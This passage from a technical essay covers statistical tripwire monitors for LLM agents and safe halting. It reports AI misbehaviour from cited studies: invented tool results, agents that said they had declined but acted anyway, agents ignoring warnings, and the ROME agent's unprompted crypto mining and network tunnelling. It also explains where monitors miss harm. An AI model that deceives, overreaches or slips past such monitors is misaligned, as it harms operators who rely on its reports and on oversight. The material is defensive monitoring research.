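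Several predictions about one action can also break the condition. If a folder holds more old logs than the agent thought, its predictions of the file count and the freed disk space will both be wrong for the same harmless reason. Counting them as two failures would take the score straight to 100. Each action should therefore contribute only one result, such as whether its main prediction held.

The 10% failure rate under a fault is also the operator's guess. A wrong guess only changes how long the monitor takes to detect a fault, and does not cause extra false alarms.

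### Faults that begin late

If the fault is present from the start, the running score takes about 38 predictions on average to reach the threshold of 100. If the fault begins after 100 successes in a row, the score has fallen to about 0.00007 by then. Reaching the threshold then takes at least seven successive failures, and the average delay rises to about 105 predictions, so the task may well end before the agent is halted.

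CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by discarding old successes. It adds the logarithms of the multipliers and never lets the total fall below zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ).

With logarithms to base 10, *x*ₜ is +1 for a failure and −0.041 for a success. The sum is never less than zero when the fault begins, however long the agent has worked without trouble. The table compares the rules for 200 predictions, again with failure rates of 1% in normal runs and 10% under a fault. The figures are approximate.

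| Rule | False alarms in normal runs | Average delay, fault from the start | Average delay, fault after 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first failure | 87% | 10 predictions | 10 |
| Running score, threshold 100 | 0.5% | 38 | 105 |
| CUSUM, threshold 2 | 6% | 33 | 33 |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 0.6% | 48 | 48 |

A CUSUM threshold of 2 corresponds to a score of 100, but it produces more false alarms because the sum keeps restarting. Raising the threshold to 3 brings false alarms back below 1% of runs. Compared with using a score of 100, this CUSUM threshold adds about ten predictions to the delay in detecting a fault present from the start, but more than halves the delay for the fault that begins later.

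A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee is about the average time between false alarms, known as the *average run length*. In general, a threshold of 3 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 normal predictions before a false alarm, though in this example the average is about 30,000. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which limit the chance of any false alarm often take longer to detect a change. Average run length is the more natural measure for an agent that works continuously for months. If the agent does separate short tasks, the operator probably cares more about the share of tasks interrupted.

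The classical theory assumes that we know how the data behave before and after the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) credits Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) with showing that CUSUM is optimal, and identifies the version for yes-or-no results as the Bernoulli CUSUM of 1999. It also notes that most work on wrongly specified versions assumes that the sum still rises, on average, after the change. With the steps used here, this holds only if more than about 4% of predictions fail. If a fault raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the sum keeps sinking back to zero, and the monitor will detect the fault only by chance. *E-detectors* (2022) relaxes some of the assumptions, with CUSUM-type methods that guarantee an average run length even when observations depend on one another.

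*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to surprise, measured separately for each channel of an agent's behaviour. This is close to the trigger described here. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a version of CUSUM learned from data detected the start of an invented passage within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. Those delays count only the passages that each detector caught.

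*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, with less encouraging results. Within 33 turns, the rules detected 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another measure caught 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In ordinary conversations, the decline began at the first turn, so there was no healthy opening period to use as a baseline. Operators should therefore expect to set these rules again for each model, using separate runs that someone has checked.

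### Ranking a run against past runs

Conformal methods avoid having to know how often predictions fail. They use ranks, like the distribution-free rule for resource limits. Suppose the monitor has the surprise of *n* past normal actions, and *k* of them were at least as surprising as the new one. The *conformal p-value* of the new action is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

If only 4 of 999 past actions were at least as surprising as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This figure can still be valid when the agent's stated probabilities are badly wrong, because the same error affects the old actions and the new one.

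The method does require comparable data. The formal condition in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) is *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. A new model, a new kind of task or a busier server can violate it. Actions within one run usually violate it too, because each step depends on the last, as when the agent lists files before it deletes them.

A monitor can avoid the problem of dependence within a run by ranking past normal runs by their highest running score and setting the threshold from those maxima. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied this idea to agents, using scores that a separate checking model gave to each step. They used labelled runs to estimate how much more likely each sequence of scores was in failed runs than in successful ones, then set the threshold from other successful runs. Ville's threshold of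 1/*α* would not have been reliable, because their likelihood ratio was an estimate.

With this method, an operator needs data from at least 299 successful runs to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of successful runs will raise an alarm. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never halts anything. On one of six datasets, stopping runs early this way kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

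A simpler rule may do nearly as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that halts a model as soon as a checker's raw score falls below a fixed threshold, chosen from past examples by a conformal method. On mathematics problems, this rule flagged wrong answers after about half the steps. The e-valuator monitors flagged them much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models when that limit was 5% or 10%.

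The choice of signal mattered more than the statistical method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained checker with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from over 90% to around 50%, at a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%. They tested written answers rather than actions, but a monitor that relies on an agent's own confidence may well have the same problem.

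Conformal p-values can also show when the past data have gone out of date. *WATCH* (2025) describes monitors that place a series of bets against the p-values. If new data resemble the old, the bets are fair and the winnings rarely grow large. A large total is evidence that the comparison is no longer valid, but it doesn't identify the reason. The software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) is designed to leave the response to the user. If an operator has just changed the model, it may be more sensible to collect new reference runs than to halt the agent.

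### How well agents are calibrated

Most of the evidence on calibration is about predicting whether an agent will complete its task, which is a broader question than whether a command will delete 12 files. Agents predict task completion badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

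| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates near 100% were right only about 20% of the time. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs, rather than to check that the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Estimates made partway through a task did not help much either. They tended to fall as the agent progressed, but they fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on another set of coding tasks. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so. *Last Step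 Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% halfway through long runs, of which only 31% succeeded. Web searches may increase overconfidence, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents using tools to gather evidence were especially prone to it.

An agent might still predict single effects well. It could find the right file and edit it exactly as predicted, but not fix the bug. The closest evidence is *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model on about 500,000 earlier runs to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including any error. On 1,700 new programs, the model correctly predicted the type of error, or that there would be no error, 86% of the time, and its predicted output matched the real output 78% of the time. The better of two much larger models without this training scored 57% and 41%.

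The trained model's accuracy rose with its confidence, which is necessary for a trigger based on predictions. It did best on outcomes that can be read from the code, predicting every syntax error, and worst on programs that ran out of time. On three tasks absent from its training, only 53% of its output predictions were right. Ko and colleagues accepted some predictions of success at confidence as low as 50%, because successful programs take the longest to run and skipping them saves the most time. They did not test whether predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

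*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a harder comparison, asking which of two machine-learning solutions would perform better. The result was weaker, with the models right 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A prediction trigger should therefore probably use narrow, physical claims about files and processes, not forecasts of how well something will work. An operator has to rely on the agent's own logs for calibration on such claims.

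### Recalibrating from logs

If an agent's "99%" predictions hold only 95% of the time, 200 of them will produce 10 failures on average instead of 2. The running score described earlier would then reach 100 in more than half of normal runs, because its average multiplier rises from 1 to about 1.36. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here because the bets are no longer fair.

To correct this, the operator collects prediction records from normal runs, groups them by stated confidence and counts the failures in each group. If 100 of 2,000 predictions with a stated confidence of 99% failed, the monitor should treat "99%" as 95%. The true failure rate could reasonably be anywhere from 4% to 6%, and using 6% is safer because the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the true rate is lower. The operator should check the correction on later runs not used to calculate it, and repeat the process when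 the model changes.

The correction makes the trigger less sensitive. If a fault still produces failures 10% of the time and normal runs now produce them 5% of the time, each failure only doubles the score. Starting from a score of 1, it takes seven successive failures, rather than two, to reach 100.

Recalibration also cannot add information that the predictions lacked. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence and its success rate from 42 percentage points to 1 by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed frequency. But the model had rated a correct solution above an incorrect one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the curve did not change that. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information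 about which predictions are likely to be right.

Training can improve an agent's predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of simulated household tasks. The average gap between confidence and outcome fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent did not get worse at the tasks. The model learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is the distinction needed for monitoring during a run.

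An operator can also sort the logs by criteria other than stated confidence, such as whether the agent listed the files before making a prediction. Suppose it did so for half of the 2,000 predictions, and that 5 of those 1,000 failed, while 95 of the other 1,000 did. The overall failure rate is still 5%, but the predictions based on a listing fail only 0.5% of the time. The monitor can halt the agent when one of those predictions fails, and only log failures among the rest.

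## How well the triggers catch unexpected behaviour

Because faults are rare, even an accurate trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, and a trigger halts 90% of faulty runs and 1% of normal ones. Only about 8% of the runs it halts would be faulty.

If half the runs in a test were faulty, 99% of the same trigger's halts would be justified. This share, called *precision*, depends on how common faults are as well as on the monitor. Researchers often test monitors on hard tasks that agents frequently fail, so a high precision reported in a paper may be a poor guide to how the monitor would do on routine work.

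### Halting on both triggers or on either

An operator with a resource trigger and a prediction trigger can halt the agent as soon as either fires, or only when both do. The table covers 100,000 runs and assumes that each trigger has the error rates above and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, both triggers fire on 81% of faulty runs (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01% of normal ones (0.01 × 0.01).

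| Rule | Faulty runs halted, of 100 | Normal runs halted, of 99,900 | Justified halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both must fire | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Either may fire | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Requiring both triggers may cost more than halting on either one. At the costs used earlier, $20 for a needless halt and $5,000 for a missed fault, requiring both costs about $95,000 per 100,000 runs, and halting on either costs about $45,000. Halting on either causes more false alarms, but they cost less than the 18 extra faults it catches would have. Requiring both is cheaper only if a missed fault costs less than about 110 times as much as a needless halt.

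That calculation, like the earlier choice of a resource limit, assumes that people investigate every halt properly. At 1,000 runs a day, halting on either trigger produces about 20 false alarms a day.

The assumption that the triggers are independent is also doubtful. When an agent finds 45 old logs where the operator expected 12, it sets off both triggers for the same harmless reason. If half of each trigger's false alarms came from tasks that were bigger than expected, and these tasks always set off both triggers, requiring both would halt about 500 normal runs instead of 10. The share of halts that are justified would fall from 89% to about 14%.

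Misses can have a common cause too. If half the faults that each trigger misses leave no sign that either could detect, halting when either one fires catches about 95% of faults instead of 99%.

An operator can check the logs for false alarms shared by the two triggers. Suppose each trigger fires on 1% of normal runs. Both would fire on about 1 normal run in 10,000 if they were independent, and on about 50 in 10,000 if they shared half their false alarms. The overlap should be smaller when the triggers use different information, for example when the resource limit comes from past runs and the prediction comes from a fresh listing of the files.

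### A monitor that flagged nearly every run

The 90% and 1% figures in these calculations are invented. Four recent studies give some idea of what real monitors and agents achieve, but none tested a resource limit or a prediction record in the form described here.

The closest thing to a resource trigger is a monitor for agents that get stuck in loops. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each message in an agent's run to a type of activity, such as searching or editing, and counted how often each type followed each other type. The result is a small map of how the agent usually behaves, with 7 to 43 states across the twelve datasets they used.

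One monitor replayed recorded runs one step at a time. It flagged a run when the agent's looping exceeded a threshold learned from earlier runs, or when the agent stayed in one state for five steps in a row. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 85.9% of the flagged runs failed, and the monitor flagged them about a third of the way through on average. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have done almost as well.

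The reported precision, share of failures caught and improvement over chance can also be used to calculate how many successful runs the monitor would have stopped.

| Dataset | Runs that failed | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 96% | 84% |
| Airline customer service | 60% | 79% | 37% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 60% | 65% |
| SWE-smith (synthetic coding tasks) | 16% | 100% | 100% |

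The monitor distinguished successful runs from failed ones only on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks it flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, and on SWE-smith it flagged every run. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every SWE-agent run would have scored slightly higher on their combined measure of precision and detection.

A stricter threshold on looping produced no false alarms on SWE-agent, but it caught only 11.3% of failures. The paper suggests this setting for automatic intervention. The test set held about 63 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 1 halt in 90 would be correct if 1 run in 1,000 were faulty, because the monitor misses most failures.

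Whether looping is a sign of failure also depends on the task. On coding tasks, failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 against 25.3 on average). On WebArena's web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more (9.9 against 6.4), perhaps because finding something on an unfamiliar site takes some going back and forth. An operator who applied the coding threshold to web tasks would be more likely to stop successful runs than failed ones.

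The study is also relevant to prediction triggers, because the same map gives a probability for the agent's next type of activity and so measures how surprising each step is. Failed runs followed familiar sequences just as closely as successful ones. On SWE-agent, a score based only on surprise ranked a failed run above a successful one 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, probably because most of those runs failed and failing behaviour was therefore typical. Adding information about what happened at each step, such as the error rate and the length of messages, raised the figure to about 80% for complete runs.

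The surprise in this study was about what the agent would do next. A prediction record covers what an action will do to the world, and a failed prediction about that may be better evidence of a fault. The study can't settle this because any unfinished or wrong task counted as a failure, and an agent that honestly tries and fails to fix a bug may have done nothing unexpected.

### Comparing a monitor with random halts

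Even a monitor that stops runs at random will reduce the number of bad outcomes, so the fair comparison for any monitor is a rule that randomly stops the same number of runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) made this comparison for a monitor of agents that use simulated tools to handle requests such as looking up weather and booking appointments.

The monitor stopped a run and withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of 600 answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding a third at random would have reduced that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

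Nearly all of that small benefit came from the rule about errors. In 85% of the cases where it fired, the agent had failed the same task when run without the monitor. The rule about numbers was right 24% of the time, well below chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. With three open models, the whole monitor did no better than random.

Even the 4 points depended on how Gurram marked the answers. The original marking compared each answer with a short description of the task, and accepted many answers that only mentioned the right city or event. A stricter check compared the agent's tool calls and reported values with what the tools should have returned. The monitor withheld 186 answers, and under the stricter check the unmonitored agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have found about 130 wrong answers. Some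 of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of tasks, but there is no sign that the monitor was better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

In a further experiment, Gurram used a fault much closer to those a tripwire should catch, changing one detail in the agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, for example from London to Manchester. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely recovered by noticing the change and repeating the call correctly.

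The rule about tool errors fired on 3.2% of 374 altered runs and on 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks. It could not detect the fault because a request for the wrong city returns as normal a result as a request for the right one. A resource trigger would also have missed the fault, because both requests use the same resources.

A prediction trigger might have caught the error, depending on what the agent predicted. A prediction that the result would be for London would have failed at once, but a prediction that the temperature would be between 5 and 25 degrees would probably have held for Manchester too. This is an inference, because the study recorded no predictions. It suggests that agents should record in advance which person, place or file an action will affect, since these are easy to predict with confidence and a mistake about them matters.

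### Invented tool results

The same study measured how often agents report results from tools that they never used. Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did this most often, in 42.5% of runs, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. GPT-4o and one version of Qwen2.5 never did. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic rule used to count these cases missed about a third of those that a language-model judge identified.

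The surrounding software caused much of the problem. An agent would request a tool and give its final answer in the same message. The software read the final answer first and ended the run, so the tool never ran, and the answer stated whatever result the model had predicted. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models used no tool. With a different interface, one of the Qwen models made tool calls in 93.5% of runs instead of 61%.

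These are older models, and better software would remove much of the problem. However, simulating the tools did not cause it. In a smaller trial with four OpenAI models, the rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Invented results are hard for both triggers to catch. An upper limit on resources will never catch an agent that does too little. The prediction cycle begins only when the monitor receives an action to run, and in these runs the request was lost before it reached the monitor. The study's monitor also missed the invented results because it had no tool result to compare with the answer.

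Two simple additions should help. An operator can set a minimum number of tool calls as well as a maximum. For example, an agent can't report today's weather without making at least one. The monitor can also check the agent's final report against the monitor's log to catch false claims.

Inactivity can also make an agent look safer than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no tool calls in 165 of 175 runs, so it was almost unaffected when Gurram altered its calls. An earlier version of the analysis had counted this inactivity as rejecting the altered calls.

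### Acting before the harm occurs

Both triggers act only after something has gone wrong. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to stop an agent earlier. An expert first defines an unsafe state, such as the stove being on when a household robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The monitor reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It learns from past runs how often each combination of facts follows another. It uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

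This method requires someone to specify the danger in advance, so it is not a tripwire, and unlike a prediction trigger, it acts on the forecast itself. Still, its tests give a good idea of how much more warning a monitor can provide if it is allowed more false alarms.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulator on driving software that was not a language model, using seven scenarios that each ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. With the threshold at 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms in tests on six kinds of safe driving. Its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than one second, and in one of those a hundredth of a second. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but also raised the false-alarm rate to 100%. With the threshold at 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

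A second test used a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed its task in 59.38%. Halting it whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also stopped most of the runs that would have completed the task, lowering completion to 10.42%. Random halts that left the same number of tasks completed would have left about 7% of runs unsafe, so the monitor was better than chance at picking out dangerous runs.

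ProbGuard seems to depend heavily on experts' definitions of what is unsafe. Cho and colleagues rebuilt it for coding and customer-service runs, which had no such definitions, and treated the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe. It then ranked failed runs above successful ones 64% of the time on average, against 82% for their own method. The comparison is hardly fair, as they recognise, but it shows how such a monitor performs when nobody can define the danger beforehand.

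The learned frequencies were also rough. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, but they calculated that a formal guarantee on the risk estimates would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks, and sometimes far more.

### Agents that saw the warning and carried on

An outside monitor would be less necessary if agents stopped by themselves when something looked wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other, which differs by a single detail that makes acting a mistake, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

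The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They declined unsuitable tasks at about the same rate whether the task called for a change, such as sending an email (63%), or only for a report (62%).

In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool result and proceeded anyway. The problem in these cases was the agent's response to the warning, which a monitor could have used.

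One task asks the agent to confirm that a legal document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The document's own details give 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. If the agent had recorded a confident prediction that the registry would list 2024, the monitor could have halted it before it wrote anything. The monitor could likewise catch a broken tool if the agent had predicted that the call would succeed. Liu and colleagues did not test such a monitor, so this too is an inference. It holds only if the agent predicts the results of lookups as well as changes.

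The triggers look less promising for the other 166 pairs, where the problem is visible in the request or in the list of available tools before the agent acts. If a user forgets to name the recipient of an email, for example, an agent may guess one and correctly predict that the email will go to that address, so neither trigger would fire.

In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped), the agent took the critical action or delivered the forbidden report but said it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that called for a change. Where the agent had changed something, the monitor's log would expose the false claim.

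Results are less stable for a single task than for the whole set. Liu and colleagues ran most models once per task. When they ran GPT-5.5 three times, its results were inconsistent on 16.2% of the tasks it should have declined, although its overall score barely changed. Seeing an agent stop once on a dangerous task is therefore weak evidence that it will stop the next time.

### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

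Benchmarks contain only the faults that somebody built into them, so real incidents are a better test of a tripwire. In late 2025, research teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had such an incident while training ROME, an experimental coding agent. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer without being prompted to do either.

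Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* reports that the team first saw alerts about unusual outgoing network traffic and suspected badly configured network settings or an intruder. The same violations then recurred in several training runs, without a clear pattern. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* also reports that the researchers first took the activity for a conventional security breach and only later traced it to the model.

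Ordinary security software detected the behaviour first, and people needed more than one run to work out what it had detected. A preset condition did fire, but it was connected to an alert and evidently did not halt the agent for good. A trigger that stops the agent automatically can act before anyone diagnoses the problem. Here, that would probably have made the first episode much shorter, even while everyone still believed in an outside intruder.

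A limit on total GPU use might not have caught the mining. The researchers' report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, describes the mining as "quietly diverting compute away from training". If training already kept the GPUs busy, the total may hardly have changed. A limit on tokens or tool calls would probably have missed it too, since a mining program needs no further instructions once it is running. The resource triggers most likely to fire would have been a limit on each program's GPU use, or an alarm for training that ran slower than expected.

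A prediction trigger would probably have fired if the record had stated that nothing else would change, and if that statement had covered running programs and network connections. Nothing suggests that ROME made such predictions. If it had honestly predicted the mining, the prediction would have come true and the trigger would not have fired, but anyone who read the record would have seen a plain statement of what the agent was about to do.

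Halting is harder to arrange during training than in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning can involve hundreds of thousands of attempts at tasks, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt thousands of them. A trigger that ends only the attempt that set it off, and saves the records of that attempt, would be less disruptive than one that stops the whole training run.

The researchers investigated their own system and concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. For a tripwire, this explanation matters less than the fact that nobody had expected the behaviour. Axios reports that the team then added tighter restrictions. Once a tripwire has revealed a kind of behaviour, designers can explicitly forbid it.

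### Harm that goes according to plan

A harmful action sets off neither trigger if it uses few resources and does exactly what the agent expected. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer in a task they should have declined. They failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

A resource trigger would have registered only one ordinary tool call. A prediction trigger would probably have fired, but only because the account held too little money for the payment to go through. The agent would have predicted that $5 million would leave the account, so if the payment had succeeded, the prediction would have come true and the monitor would have let the agent continue.

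Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a slower version of the same problem, in which a robot starts boiling water for dinner and is then asked to fetch a package from the porch. Each action takes little effort and has the expected result. The danger comes from leaving the stove unattended for minutes, and the robot may not have predicted what could happen in that time. ProbGuard can catch this case because an expert anticipated the danger.

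In both examples the agent correctly predicts what its action will do but is wrong to do it. Neither a better forecast of the immediate effects nor a tighter budget would help. A second predictor could help if it forecast further ahead, to the pot boiling dry, or if it had information the agent lacked, such as who is supposed to receive the money. Otherwise the operator needs a rule against large transfers or a person to approve them, so someone still has to foresee that harm.

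## Stopping safely once a trigger fires

A trigger that responds to an observed effect fires after the first harm, so halting the agent can only prevent further harm. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) explains that a monitor can block an action before releasing it, but afterwards can only stop the agent, alert someone or try to repair the damage.

### How much damage a halt allows

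The damage before a halt is at most the agent's rate of action multiplied by the detection delay:

*D* ≤ *rT*.

An agent that can delete files at a maximum rate of *r* = 500 a second can delete 1,000 before a monitor with a delay of *T* = 2 seconds stops it. That delay could include up to one second before the monitor next lists the files, half a second to compare the new list with the previous one, and half a second to kill the process.

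A monitor that checks only between commands must also wait for the current command to end. The single command that deleted 1,240 logs ran for two seconds, and halting the agent after it ended would have saved none of them.

The formula also gives the fastest rate an operator should allow. With a 2-second delay, an operator who can tolerate the loss of 20 files should cap the agent at 10 deletions a second. Deleting 1,240 files would then take about two minutes, which hardly matters for a clean-up. The service that carries out the deletions should enforce the cap as a hard limit.

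Small first batches also limit the damage. The agent deletes one file and waits for the monitor to check the result, then deletes 10, then 100, then the rest. If the command is wrong about every file, only one file is lost. A rarer mistake may not show up until the last and largest batch. If 1 file in 100 should have been kept, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first 111 deletions include no such file.

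Checkpoints, such as disk snapshots, let the operator recover from what the agent does, but they don't limit it. Restoring a whole disk also discards whatever other people have saved since the snapshot, so taking snapshots often reduces how much work is lost.

None of these helps with a $5 million payment, because the first action does all the damage. The operator has to require approval beforehand or delay the effect. An agent can move old logs to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them, and a mail server can hold the agent's messages in a queue for ten minutes. The halt comes in time if the hold lasts longer than it takes to detect the problem and the halt also freezes the queue. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for cars and robots. If a critical uncertainty remains before an irreversible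 action, the system should gather more information, wait, or use a backup, provided that waiting or the backup is feasible.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it works | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Nothing depends on its next step | It holds a lock that others need, or is halfway through a change |
| End the run | The task can start again from the beginning | Its unfinished work remains, but the record of what it was doing is lost |
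| Undo its actions | A tested snapshot exists and nobody else has changed the files | Effects have left the system, or the cause is still unknown |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The system must keep running | The system is already in a state the controller can't handle |
| Ask a person | The situation can wait for an answer | Harm continues in the meantime, or the person approves out of habit |

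Halting an agent immediately can cause harm if it is partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database table, and the website already reads from that table. If a monitor halts the agent after 60% of the records have moved, the website can't find the other 40%. Planning the stopping points in advance can prevent this. The agent can copy the records while the website keeps using the old table, then switch the website over only after someone has checked the copy. A halt during the copying would then affect no customers.

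If an agent works in batches that the database either completes or cancels as a whole, the monitor can let the current batch finish before it halts the agent. This adds the length of a batch to the detection delay. If the batch itself is causing the damage, the monitor should cancel it.

Physical systems have fewer safe stopping points. Ma and colleagues describe a humanoid robot carrying a load over ground that may be slippery. The robot may have to adjust its footing before waiting, since freezing mid-step could make it fall. They also note that a car that repeatedly waits can cause a deadlock or make other drivers behave less predictably.

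### Monitors that cut a run short and monitors that edit it

The rules a monitor can enforce depend on how it can interfere with a program. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes the main types of monitor. The simplest, due to Fred Schneider, is the *truncation automaton*, which ends a run when the program is about to break a rule. It can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite point and that nothing later can repair, such as "Never delete a file outside this folder." It can't enforce "Release every lock you take", because a program that holds a lock may still release it, and ending the run before then would itself break the rule.

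Jay Ligatti and colleagues added more powerful monitors. A suppression automaton skips an action and lets the program continue, an insertion automaton performs actions on the program's behalf, and an edit automaton can do both. For example, an edit automaton can hold back the withdrawal in a bank transfer until the program also requests the deposit, then carry out both, so no money moves if the program never requests the deposit.

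*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits the same researchers with two standards for judging such monitors. *Soundness* requires every run the monitor lets through to obey the rule, so a miss violates it. *Transparency* requires the monitor to leave a run unchanged if it already obeys the rule, which rules out false alarms.

A prediction trigger is weaker than Schneider's monitor because it detects a violation only after it happens. It can prevent further actions after an unexpected effect, but not the effect itself. If it halts an agent that holds a lock, something else has to release the lock, which requires the ability to insert actions.

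Insertion is practical when engineers know the correct action in advance. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) describes a monitor for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment. If the controller fails to act correctly by the end of its cycle, the monitor inserts the necessary action. A monitor could not complete an arbitrary task for a language-model agent this way, but it could release a lock, cancel a database transaction or revoke an access key.

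In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested suppression directly on language-model agents. They gave agents projects whose steps had to happen in a certain order, usually only once. A large Qwen3 model that did not reason before each turn handled 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation to go on. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and explicit instructions at every turn raised it to 84%. When a gate also refused actions that broke the rules, the figure reached 98%.

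The gate can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one, and its decisions can be wrong. In a test where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due, a smaller model performed worse with the gate's decisions enforced than with no help. Blocking actions therefore suits rules that software can check exactly, such as whether a step has already happened.

### The Simplex architecture

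When a system has to keep running, control engineers often use the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. An advanced controller does the work, but nobody has proved it safe. A simpler backup controller is less capable, but engineers have verified it. A decision module chooses between them in a repeating cycle:

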